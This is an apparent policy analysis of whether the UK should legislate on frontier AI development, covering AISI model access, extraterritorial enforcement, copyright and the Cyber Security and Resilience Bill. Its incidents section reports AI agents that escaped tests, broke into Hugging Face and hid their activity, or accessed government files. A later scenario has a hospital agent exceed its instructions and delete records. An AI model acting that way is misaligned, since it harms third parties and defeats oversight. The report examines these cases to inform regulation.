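Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

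In the last week of September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Until then, withholding had looked like Anthropic's own decision. According to Politico's account, relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

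It was therefore the US government that blocked access, and the companies seem to have complied. An American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", because the companies are American. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early look at GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished their own review of that model.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relays a Telegraph story that the White House gave way after lobbying by Narayan. On 12 October he announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The block lasted about six weeks if it began with Mythos 5.1, or less than three weeks counting from the first reports of the American request. It is uncertain how much access AISI regained. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned Anthropic and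 OpenAI. The Indian Express noted that he did not list all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed losing access more widely.

Even a six-week block can stop AISI from testing a model before its release. On 22 September, while the block was apparently in force, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two further GPT-6 models. If the reports are right, AISI could examine these models only after customers had them, too late for any problems it found to be fixed before launch.

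Narayan's condition for considering binding rules was that voluntary arrangements had failed. An important part of them did fail for a while in September, and ministers fixed it by diplomacy, which may well have been the quickest remedy. If a British law had given AISI a right to the models, Anthropic would have faced a legal duty in Britain and a contrary request from the US government, and it might still have followed the request. The companies had been cooperating until their government intervened, so the episode is poor evidence that developers need forcing. It more strongly suggests that access can disappear without any developer breaking its word. Narayan conceded this when he said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

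### Agents that reached outside systems

AISI tests what AI models might do, but in 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations, mostly while the agents' developers were testing them. These incidents are the most direct evidence on whether developers can control their systems before release. A further question is whether a British law on AI development would have applied to each one.

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rough adds that the agents took steps to conceal their activity. A law on development, unlike one that took effect at release, could have required OpenAI to contain its agents during tests and report the breach, but only if Parliament had written it to cover American companies. The same is true of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed from its own testing.

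The government responded by setting up a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents. According to Rough, Computer Weekly compared the team to first responders. Such a team can limit the damage after an agent escapes, but it cannot require developers to make their tests more secure. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers what reporting rules applied to incidents like this and whether they still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

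In September Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Since an American company's agent had entered an Australian system, a British law would have applied only if it covered foreign developers and incidents abroad. Such a law might still have been useful, because a similar breach could happen in Britain. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the breach had taken months to detect and disclose. He argued that companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so a duty to report will achieve little unless they also monitor their agents in real time.

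One incident happened in Britain, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) was responsible for it. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which staff gave agents a security challenge and access to the open internet. They ran it 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and published an account a week later.

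A law that bound only developers would not have applied to this test, because AISI is not a developer. Supporters of compulsory testing have to accept that testing can itself be dangerous, and that a law sending more models to outside testers should also set safety standards for those testers. Opponents have to explain how existing law would have dealt with the incident. An offence under the Computer Misuse Act requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised, and here the people in charge found out about the access only afterwards. AISI told the public quickly, but no AI law required it to.

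The cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November is a different kind of case. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", but nothing in his account suggests that an agent had escaped from a developer's test. The department took services offline as a precaution, and Burnham said there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data, LBC reported. When he spoke, investigators did not know who was behind the attack. If criminals or a hostile state used AI as a tool, they broke existing law on computer misuse. A law on AI development would matter only indirectly, by making a powerful model harder to misuse, and its relevance here depends on which model the attackers used. On the available evidence, the attack does not show that the UK needs such a law.

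### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 30 November, Burnham read from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the government published that afternoon. In it, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was accelerating. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. The directors told Burnham that this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

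They described how far the process would go as "highly uncertain", including whether AI could ever do the work alone. They qualified their main conclusion, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They were firmer about today's safeguards, writing that safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They did not go as far as predicting that the techniques will fail.

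Given the directors' uncertainty, a minister could reasonably say that Parliament should not write detailed rules for a process that the government's own experts cannot yet describe. But the letter also warns that signs of recursive self-improvement may become available only after it has begun, according to Politico as relayed in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If so, regulators who wait for an identifiable harm, as Narayan preferred in February, could act too late to prevent harm from self-improvement.

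The letter also exposes a weakness in the voluntary system. AISI mostly sees a model shortly before its release, but its directors are worried about what happens earlier, when a company uses its unreleased models to help build the next ones. A developer can cooperate fully with pre-release testing and still tell the government very little about this internal use. The BIST Committee counts weak controls on such use among the main gaps in the UK's safeguards.

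### What a law would cost the economy

A speaker in the House of Lords said on 4 June 2026 that the UK government "fears impeding growth" and points to the damage regulation has done to innovation in Europe. The speaker accepted that Europe had suffered but denied that regulation was incompatible with growth, noting that ministers were already passing a cross-sector cybersecurity law (the debate is on Parallel Parliament). Businesses are less divided over this than the slogans suggest. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, welcomed the government's October plans on incident reporting while warning against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". She objected to heavy duties, which a short law on reporting need not contain.

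The largest figure in this argument comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants a law. It wrote that AI could make the economy "up to £400 billion larger after ten years". The committee applied an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to the current size of the British economy. The OECD estimated that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour.

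The £400 billion figure assumes the top of that range. The committee says an extra 1.3 per cent is worth £38 billion a year, which implies an economy of about £2.9 trillion. Ten years of growth at that extra rate would make the economy nearly 14 per cent larger, or roughly £400 billion. An extra 0.4 points would add about £12 billion a year and make the economy about 4 per cent larger after ten years, or £120 billion. The committee did write "up to", but its headline figure is more than three times the low estimate. Both figures assume that people work as much as they do now, so that every gain in productivity becomes a gain in output.

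Both ends of the range estimate what AI might be worth rather than what a law would cost, so an opponent of legislation would still have to show how much of the gain a law would delay or destroy. If a law delayed the whole benefit by a year, the economy would be smaller by roughly one year's extra output, or £12 billion to £38 billion a year, for as long as the delay lasted. That would be a serious loss. But most of the gain would come from ordinary firms using AI, and a testing duty on a handful of frontier developers would not stop an accountant using a model that is already on sale. The duty would have to keep new models out of Britain for a long time, or discourage firms from using the ones they have, to cost anything like that much.

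The committee thinks a law would do the opposite. It argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It says safeguards would give businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to adopt AI. It also expects Britain to earn money from AI assurance, the business of checking other companies' systems. A legal requirement for independent checks would bring that industry customers.

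Ministers themselves have said that the right regulatory regime "will drive AI trust and adoption across the economy". Handley Gill's written evidence to the JCHR quoted this from the government's response to a plan for expanding the use of AI. Doing without a law can also put businesses off. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* recalls that, when the Conservatives proposed relying on existing regulators, its authors asked whether firms would face uncertainty and inconsistent rules.

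The claim about trust is plausible, but the committee has not measured it, and it is more likely to hold for some rules than others. A small firm choosing software to screen job applicants may well feel safer if the law sets standards for such tools. It probably gives little thought to how OpenAI contains its agents during tests, at least until an accident makes the news. The cost of a law also depends on the rules it contains. If every company using AI had to assess its systems and keep records, thousands of small firms would have to pay for the work, which is why even the JCHR wants lighter requirements for low-risk systems. Duties on frontier development would fall on a few of the world's richest technology companies, so the growth objection is much weaker against a law confined to them.

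## Whether a British law could bind developers abroad

American and Chinese companies make most frontier models and train them mainly in their own countries. Critics of a British law on AI development therefore often object that it would govern very little development. Even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants a law, accepts that most leading developers have their headquarters in those two countries, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

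Parliament can make rules about what companies do abroad, so a British AI law need not apply only to development on British soil. Under the Bribery Act 2010, for example, a foreign company that does part of its business in the UK can commit an offence by failing to prevent bribery elsewhere. In 2020 Airbus, which has its headquarters in France, agreed to pay almost €1 billion to settle a British case under that Act.

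Enforcing a British law against developers abroad is harder than passing one. British officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas, and American courts do not generally collect other countries' fines. A British regulator therefore needs leverage through something the developer has in the UK, such as computers, staff or customers.

### Training in Britain and the copyright claim

A regulator would have the most power over training in a British data centre. It could inspect the site, order the developer to improve its security or pause the training, and go to court if the developer refused. It could also order the owner of the data centre to switch off the computers.

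Very little frontier training seems to happen in Britain. Onward's *Permission to learn*, a think-tank paper that argues for looser copyright rules, says that none of the most prominent language models are trained in the UK. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that many British developers fine-tune models from countries such as the United States or China, which means they train them further for particular tasks.

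Narayan has suggested that the UK does not need a law against building superintelligence because it effectively has one already. Breese reports that he said at the Labour conference in autumn 2026 that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual design. He also said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

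Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in the UK generally needs the owner's permission. Developers make copies when they collect and process text or pictures for training. The Act has exceptions for some temporary copies and for data mining in non-commercial research, but neither clearly allows a company to gather billions of works for a commercial model. Ministers had wanted to add the opt-out exception that musicians opposed, but most respondents to the consultation rejected it too. In March 2026 the UK government said it no longer preferred that option and would not change the law until it was confident of the results.

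But needing permission to copy doesn't amount to a ban on training, because a developer can use its own material, out-of-copyright works or works it has licensed. In 2023 Getty Images, a picture agency, and the chipmaker Nvidia launched an image generator trained entirely on Getty's licensed library. Licensing enough text for a frontier language model would be much harder and more expensive. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS whom Breese quotes, thinks this is what Narayan meant in practice, but says Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Buyers adds that a developer who trained on unlicensed work would be unlikely to commit a crime. The main risk would be a lawsuit from the owners, who might accept money instead of stopping the project.

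Copyright law also does nothing to make a model safe. A developer that had bought licences for all its data could train a dangerous model without infringing copyright. A developer that did not want to buy licences could train its model abroad and sell it in Britain.

### What Getty v Stability AI decided

Getty tested that last possibility in court when it sued Stability AI, a London company, in 2023 over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reported that Getty accused the company of taking 12 million pictures from its website without permission.

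Getty had no direct proof that Stability had copied the pictures in the UK. According to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, by Bird & Bird, the law firm that represented Stability, Getty asked the court to infer this because Stability was a British company and employed developers in Britain. At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses said that all the training had taken place on cloud servers outside the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability's limited records made it hard to establish what had happened where, and that Getty had not followed up some leads properly. Getty dropped the claim about training. It also dropped a claim about the images the model produced, after Stability blocked the prompts Getty had complained about.

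Getty kept a claim about importing under the 1988 Act, which restricts dealing in an "infringing copy". This can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty argued that the model was such an article. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in the High Court in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). She accepted that an article could be intangible, as a model is, but found that Stable Diffusion had only learned patterns from the pictures and did not store them, according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*. Getty won only a small part of its case, on trade marks, because some of the model's images carried Getty's watermarks.

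So the court did not decide whether a company may train on unlicensed work in Britain. In a later High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge required the order dismissing the training claim to record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on it. She also allowed Getty to appeal the decision on importing.

Getty's appeal went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Popple and Acton (2026) expected it to focus on the meaning of "infringing copy". If Getty wins that argument, the judges will also have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright, as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out. British copyright law could then penalise the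 sale of a model because of how its developer trained it abroad. Sidley Austin's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* says that under the High Court's ruling, companies that train elsewhere "face little legal threat" in Britain. The law firm Mills & Reeve warned that this could discourage developers from training in the UK.

Stability was a British company with British developers, but that did not help Getty's copyright claim, because infringement depends on where the copying happens. If a law on AI development worked the same way, a London company could avoid it by renting computers in Ohio. Parliament could prevent this by placing the duty on the company, wherever its computers are.

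### Companies and staff in Britain

Such a duty would matter most for Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London and leads Google's work on its Gemini models. A regulator could demand documents, question staff, inspect offices and fine the British company, and English courts could enforce the fine. Parliament could also make senior managers criminally liable if the company withheld information, as it did for online services in the Online Safety Act 2023. If the regulator also had the power to stop development, it could order the London teams to suspend work on a model.

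But an order to DeepMind would affect only what DeepMind controls. Google could keep a model's parameters on American servers and let executives in California decide what to do with the model. DeepMind could then truthfully say it was unable to halt the project. Google could also move some of the work to another country, although it would risk losing researchers who wanted to stay in London.

OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices but do more of their work in the United States. A law that applied only to companies developing models in Britain would therefore put the heaviest burden on Google, which has the most British staff. If the law applied to every frontier developer selling in Britain, Google would have less reason to move its work abroad.

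### Sales to British customers

Slaughter and May note that developers train most generative models outside the UK and bring them to the British market later. At that point, a regulator could ask for safety evidence, require an independent test or forbid the sale. If a developer ignored the regulator, the regulator could fine it or ask a court to order other companies, such as payment firms and internet providers, to stop dealing with the service.

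The Online Safety Act already works much like this. It applies to foreign services with a significant number of British users. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to restrict access to a service in the UK.

The results have varied with how much a company has to lose in Britain. Pornhub, which has Canadian owners, introduced age checks in July 2025, when the duty took effect. In January 2026 Ofcom investigated X after its AI tool, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. X announced restrictions within days, although other governments were also pressing it to act. But when Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information, 4chan refused to pay. It had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

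UK data protection law also applies to some foreign companies, including those that offer services to people in Britain or monitor their behaviour. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than £7.5 million for collecting images of people in the UK. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because it thought the law did not cover Clearview's services to foreign police forces. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal ruled that the law did apply and sent the case back.

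The large frontier developers would find it harder to ignore a British regulator than 4chan or Clearview did, because they have London offices and many paying customers in Britain. They have also shown some willingness to accept foreign rules. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and foreign developers must normally appoint a representative in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice on how to comply with the Act, while Meta refused. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But these powers began only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge them by.

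The EU Act also shows how a law based on sales can require information about development. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but a company that wants to sell a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it trained and tested the model. A British law could require similar records, as well as information about how the company had used the model internally.

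A regulator cannot make a developer give up more than the British market is worth to it, however large the fines in the Act. Suppose a company has revenue of £40 billion a year, including £1.5 billion from Britain. A fine of 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue would be £4 billion, more than it receives from Britain in two and a half years. The company would probably accept a few weeks of testing to keep its British customers. If it had to pay the maximum fine or give up a project central to its business, it might stop selling in Britain, and British firms would lose its products.

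### Models that anyone can copy

The objection that a British law could not bind developers abroad is strongest for open-weight models from companies with no business in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, and expects their low cost to speed up adoption. A regulator could order British websites to remove the files, stop British cloud companies from offering the model, or forbid its use in particular services. These orders would affect law-abiding businesses, but they would not recall the copies people had already downloaded, and a criminal could keep using one.

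Safeguards before release would be more useful, but a British regulator could not impose them on a company with no staff or customers in Britain. It would have to rely on that company's government. It would have more influence over Google, which publishes some open-weight models and has staff and customers in Britain.

### From a Texas data centre to a British customer

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas from January to March. From April to September its staff use the model to write software and help build its successor. In October the company starts selling the model in Britain, where it already has an office and sells an older model.

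| Stage | What a British duty could require | What a regulator could do if the company refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Training, January to March** | Tell the regulator about the project and keep records of safety tests | Fine the company and collect the money from its British business, but not enter the data centre or halt the training |
| **Internal use, April to September** | Report serious incidents and explain what staff are using the model for | Fine the company or warn that it may not sell the new model in Britain, but not switch the model off |
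| **Sale, from October** | Provide the earlier records and allow an independent test before launch | Block the sale in Britain |
| **After the sale** | Report new incidents and correct serious faults | Have the British service suspended, while the company continues to use the model and sell it elsewhere |

The regulator can act in the first two stages because the company is already in Britain. If this were the company's first British product, the regulator would have little power over it before October. In October the regulator could still ask for the earlier records, as British medicines regulators ask for the results of foreign trials before they approve a drug. A company that planned to sell in Britain would so have reason to keep good records from January.

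Records would not prevent an accident during the summer, however. If the company's agents escaped from a test in May, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face, a British reporting duty might ensure ministers heard about it quickly, but only the company or the American authorities could stop the test. By October, the model might have done most of its work on the successor, and blocking its sale in Britain would not undo that.

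The same limit would apply to a ban on superintelligence. Alex Sobel's private member's bill aims to prevent its development within the UK "and beyond", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A British court could enforce a ban against DeepMind's London teams and penalise an American company through its business in Britain, but it could not close the company's laboratory in California.

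### American pressure and British leverage

The United States might retaliate against such a law. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority for national and economic security, according to the Associated Press (2026). In February 2025 he threatened tariffs on countries that tax or regulate American technology companies in ways he considers unfair. That December his government paused a technology agreement with the UK, reportedly because of wider trade disputes that included Britain's tax on digital services. Both steps suggest that ministers would have to consider the effect on trade, although neither was a response to a British law on frontier AI.

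A British order that reaches customers abroad can provoke both a company and its government. In early 2025, newspapers reported that the UK had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data its customers stored online, including customers abroad. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users rather than weaken it. American officials objected, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Newspapers later reported a new order limited to British users. An AI law may be easier to defend in Washington if it sets conditions for selling in Britain without trying to control what American companies do for customers elsewhere.

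American policy may also change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. The Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to include more incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement. If it became law, American developers would already be producing much of the information a British regulator might want. But Trump could veto the bill, and the Democratic majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate are too small to override him without Republican votes.

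Britain has some leverage in the meantime. Its market is smaller than the EU's, but developers could comply with British rules cheaply if they could reuse the documents they prepare for the EU. It would also be harder for them to leave several countries than one, so Britain has a reason to seek common rules through the Manchester Compact, the agreement Burnham wants G20 leaders to reach in November 2027.

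AISI's expertise gives the UK a different kind of influence. Developers get skilled testers who may find dangerous faults before customers do, and the American government's own testing body is much smaller. This may have helped Narayan when he reportedly persuaded the White House to restore AISI's access to new models. But threatening to stop testing a company's models would be a weak tactic in a dispute, because British ministers would lose their own best source of information about them.

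## Adding AI rules to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Parliament is already considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the 2018 regulations on the computer systems behind essential services. The bill would apply to some foreign companies because of the services they provide in Britain. In October 2026 the government started adding AI rules to it.

The Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee examined it on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords then added a clause on AI agents, and MPs debated the amended bill on 24 November. Six days later Downing Street promised a further amendment. At the start of December the bill had completed its main stages in the Lords, but Parliament had not settled the final wording.

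### Whom the bill covers and what it requires

The 2018 regulations apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that the list is so precise because "we regulate only where we must". The bill adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that these companies are covered if they provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established.

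Regulators could also designate a company as a critical supplier to an essential service. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan told MPs that a company's size was an imperfect guide to the risk it posed, and that this power would let regulators include smaller providers.

Organisations covered by the bill must protect their systems and report serious incidents. A government factsheet, *Summary of the Bill*, lists power cuts, equipment failure and human error among the risks, as well as hacking and ransomware. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each in its own field. An organisation must send its regulator a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 72, according to Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms trade body. The National Cyber Security Centre gets a copy. As introduced in November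 2025, the bill set maximum fines of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for the most serious breaches, and £10 million or 2 per cent for lesser ones.

The bill does not cover government departments. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, 10 Downing Street said the promised amendment would commit ministers to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services. The bill's reporting duties would therefore probably not have applied to the attack that Burnham described to MPs.

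### Powers to add requirements later

The bill leaves much of the detail to secondary legislation. Ministers could use regulations to name further activities as essential and set security requirements for the organisations that carry them out. They could also direct a regulated organisation to act when national security is at risk. Burnham was presumably thinking of powers like these when he told the Liaison Committee that the bill already provides ways to add requirements.

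Under the bill as introduced, ministers can name an activity as essential only if the economy or daily life depends on it. Running a model that hospitals and banks rely on might meet that test one day, but training a model that nobody outside the company has used would not, however dangerous the model was. Ministers would therefore find it hard to use this power to regulate frontier development.

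Some peers already think the bill gives ministers too much discretion. The Lords committee that examines delegated powers objected to the part of clause 40 that lets the Secretary of State amend the Act by regulations to change what official reports on the cyber rules must cover. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed removing this power, mainly to get ministers to explain it, according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. This power is minor compared with the one to regulate new activities.

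### The measures announced on 12 October

In a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said the government was considering three additions to the cyber rules:

- ways to identify and report near misses
- ways to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations
- ways to understand AI incidents properly, so that organisations share lessons and prevent future harm.

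The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) linked the plans to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It said the plans would cover the risk of losing control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight. Narayan promised to work through the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". This suggests he expected the organisations running essential services, rather than AI developers, to carry out most of the plans.

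The rest of the package did not depend on the bill. Narayan extended a programme that uses frontier AI to strengthen government computer systems. Its two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and would explore verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they build and run their systems. Verification could eventually matter a great deal to a frontier law, because without it a regulator would have to trust much of what developers said, but for now the government was only offering to support research.

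Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute correctly said that the October announcement put no obligation on AI developers. Palo Alto Networks welcomed the plans for incident reporting, provided that the government avoided heavy-handed rules. Technology companies can easily welcome such a plan, since hospitals and water companies would do most of the work.

### The government's AI clause

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment adding a clause on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that it would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. This partly answers Polo, who had also complained about the lack of a new regulatory power, but it does not give her a timetable. Whether it would impose any obligation on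 developers depends on regulations ministers have yet to write.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, writes that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for any that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, describes a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident.

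The two accounts are compatible if ministers can order inspections and tests as part of an investigation. But in Miller's account they could order them only after something had gone wrong, whereas Smith's sounds more like routine supervision. Miller's narrower account seems more likely, because he wrote after the Commons debate and Telecompaper's summary also focuses on incidents.

Smith complained that the government had tabled the clause at the last stage where substantial changes were possible, leaving one day to examine it. MPs did discuss the AI rules again in November, but they learned little. According to Miller, the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. Without examples, it is hard for MPs to judge whether the power is too broad.

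Smith also warned that regulation could delay British access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused at least some of the delays there. The four-point gap with the EU gives a rough idea of what heavier regulation might add, though the two markets differ in other ways.

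### Amendments from backbenchers and peers

In the Commons, Alex Sobel proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres or the AI models running in them. His amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would have allowed a minister to use them if the minister had "reasonable grounds" to believe that an AI system in a data centre had helped to compromise relevant computer systems. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, but could have challenged an order in the High Court.

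Sobel's amendment seems to have failed, since Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called them a "vital safety net". The government rejected them. It said that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

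That answer works for a model running in Texas, but the amendments also concerned data centres in Britain, which ministers could shut down. TechRadar's contributor, who works for the software company ThoughtSpot, makes a better objection. Large organisations run thousands of models, agents and other services on shared infrastructure, and shutting all of it down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent itself. This objection supports a power to shut off individual systems, which Sobel's version would also have allowed.

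Other peers wanted to change who enforces the rules. Lord Tarassenko's three amendments would have given AISI statutory powers. Miller mentions only one new AI clause in the amended bill, on gathering information, so these amendments probably failed. Lord Birt thought the bill left out too much of the economy, so he proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding sectors. Mondaq reported that the government rejected the idea of a single regulator.

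### Could the bill cover a frontier developer?

The most obvious way for the bill to cover OpenAI or Anthropic would be to designate the company as a critical supplier. Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, says a regulator could designate a supplier that serves only one regulated organisation, if that organisation depends on it heavily enough. The supplier could object and appeal.

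But the bill as introduced requires a critical supplier to supply the regulated organisation directly. Anthropic would meet that condition if it sold an energy company access to a model. If a British software company used Anthropic's model in a maintenance tool and sold the tool to the energy company, only the software company would be a direct supplier. Smith thinks developers of open-weight models could be covered too, but if the energy company downloads such a model, it is doubtful that the developer has supplied anything in the bill's sense.

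The regulator would also have to show that a failure of the supplier's systems could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. Few hospitals or power stations are likely to depend that heavily on a single AI model today, but more will if they hand important tasks to AI agents.

Even if a developer were designated, its duties would concern the service it supplied. A regulator could expect the developer to keep that service secure and running, but would have little reason to ask how it trained its next model or how its staff used an unreleased one. The bill would not have required OpenAI to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing them internally rather than supplying them to an essential service. The bill also would not deal with the accelerating use of AI to build new models, which AISI's directors described to Burnham.

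A developer that ran a large data centre in Britain would have duties as its operator. Travers Smith explains that the rules cover the building and its computers, power, cooling and security. They would help protect a model from theft, but would not cover whether the company could train it safely.

Ministers may also gain influence over developers through their customers. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August the government proposed further amendments, including a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. Mondaq reported that Lord Holmes said the amendments could force companies to send technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. If Parliament agrees, ministers might be able to stop British hospitals and power stations from buying the products of a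 developer that refused safety tests. But the developer could still sell to everyone else, and the hospitals would lose a product they wanted.

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI. Ministers can use the bill to find out what went wrong when AI disrupts an essential service, but they would need a different law to supervise what developers do before they have customers.

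### An agent harms a hospital

Suppose an NHS trust in England uses an AI agent to schedule operations. A British software company built the agent on an American developer's model, which the agent accesses over the internet. While trying to clear a backlog, the agent goes beyond its instructions and deletes thousands of appointments and test results. The hospital cancels operations for three days, and a patient who needed urgent surgery becomes seriously ill.

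| | Whom it must tell | What else it owes under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| **The hospital trust** | The Health Secretary's department, which regulates health services under these rules, within 24 hours and again within 72, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre | Proportionate steps to protect its systems |
| **The software company** | Its own regulator, if it counts as a managed IT provider. Ministers would set a critical supplier's duties in regulations | Security duties if the bill covers it, otherwise only what it promised the hospital by contract |
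| **The American developer** | Nobody, unless a regulator has designated it or it is covered for some other reason | Possibly information for investigators under the new AI clause |

The hospital has the clearest duty but probably knows least about the cause. It can report that the records are gone and when they went, but the software company may be the only one with the agent's instructions, and only the developer can examine the model in detail. The new clause would help if it let investigators question both companies. If it doesn't cover the developer, investigators may never learn whether the same fault could affect other hospitals.

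Contracts may not help much either. techUK (2026), the technology industry's trade body, expects organisations to hand decisions to models, agents and cloud platforms from several companies, with responsibility spread between them. It says the largest providers will not have accepted the liabilities that a traditional outsourcing company once did.

If the agent had left the records alone but put patients in a dangerous order, every computer would have worked normally. The hospital might then have treated the error as a patient safety problem rather than a cyber incident, and even its duty to report within 24 hours might not have applied.

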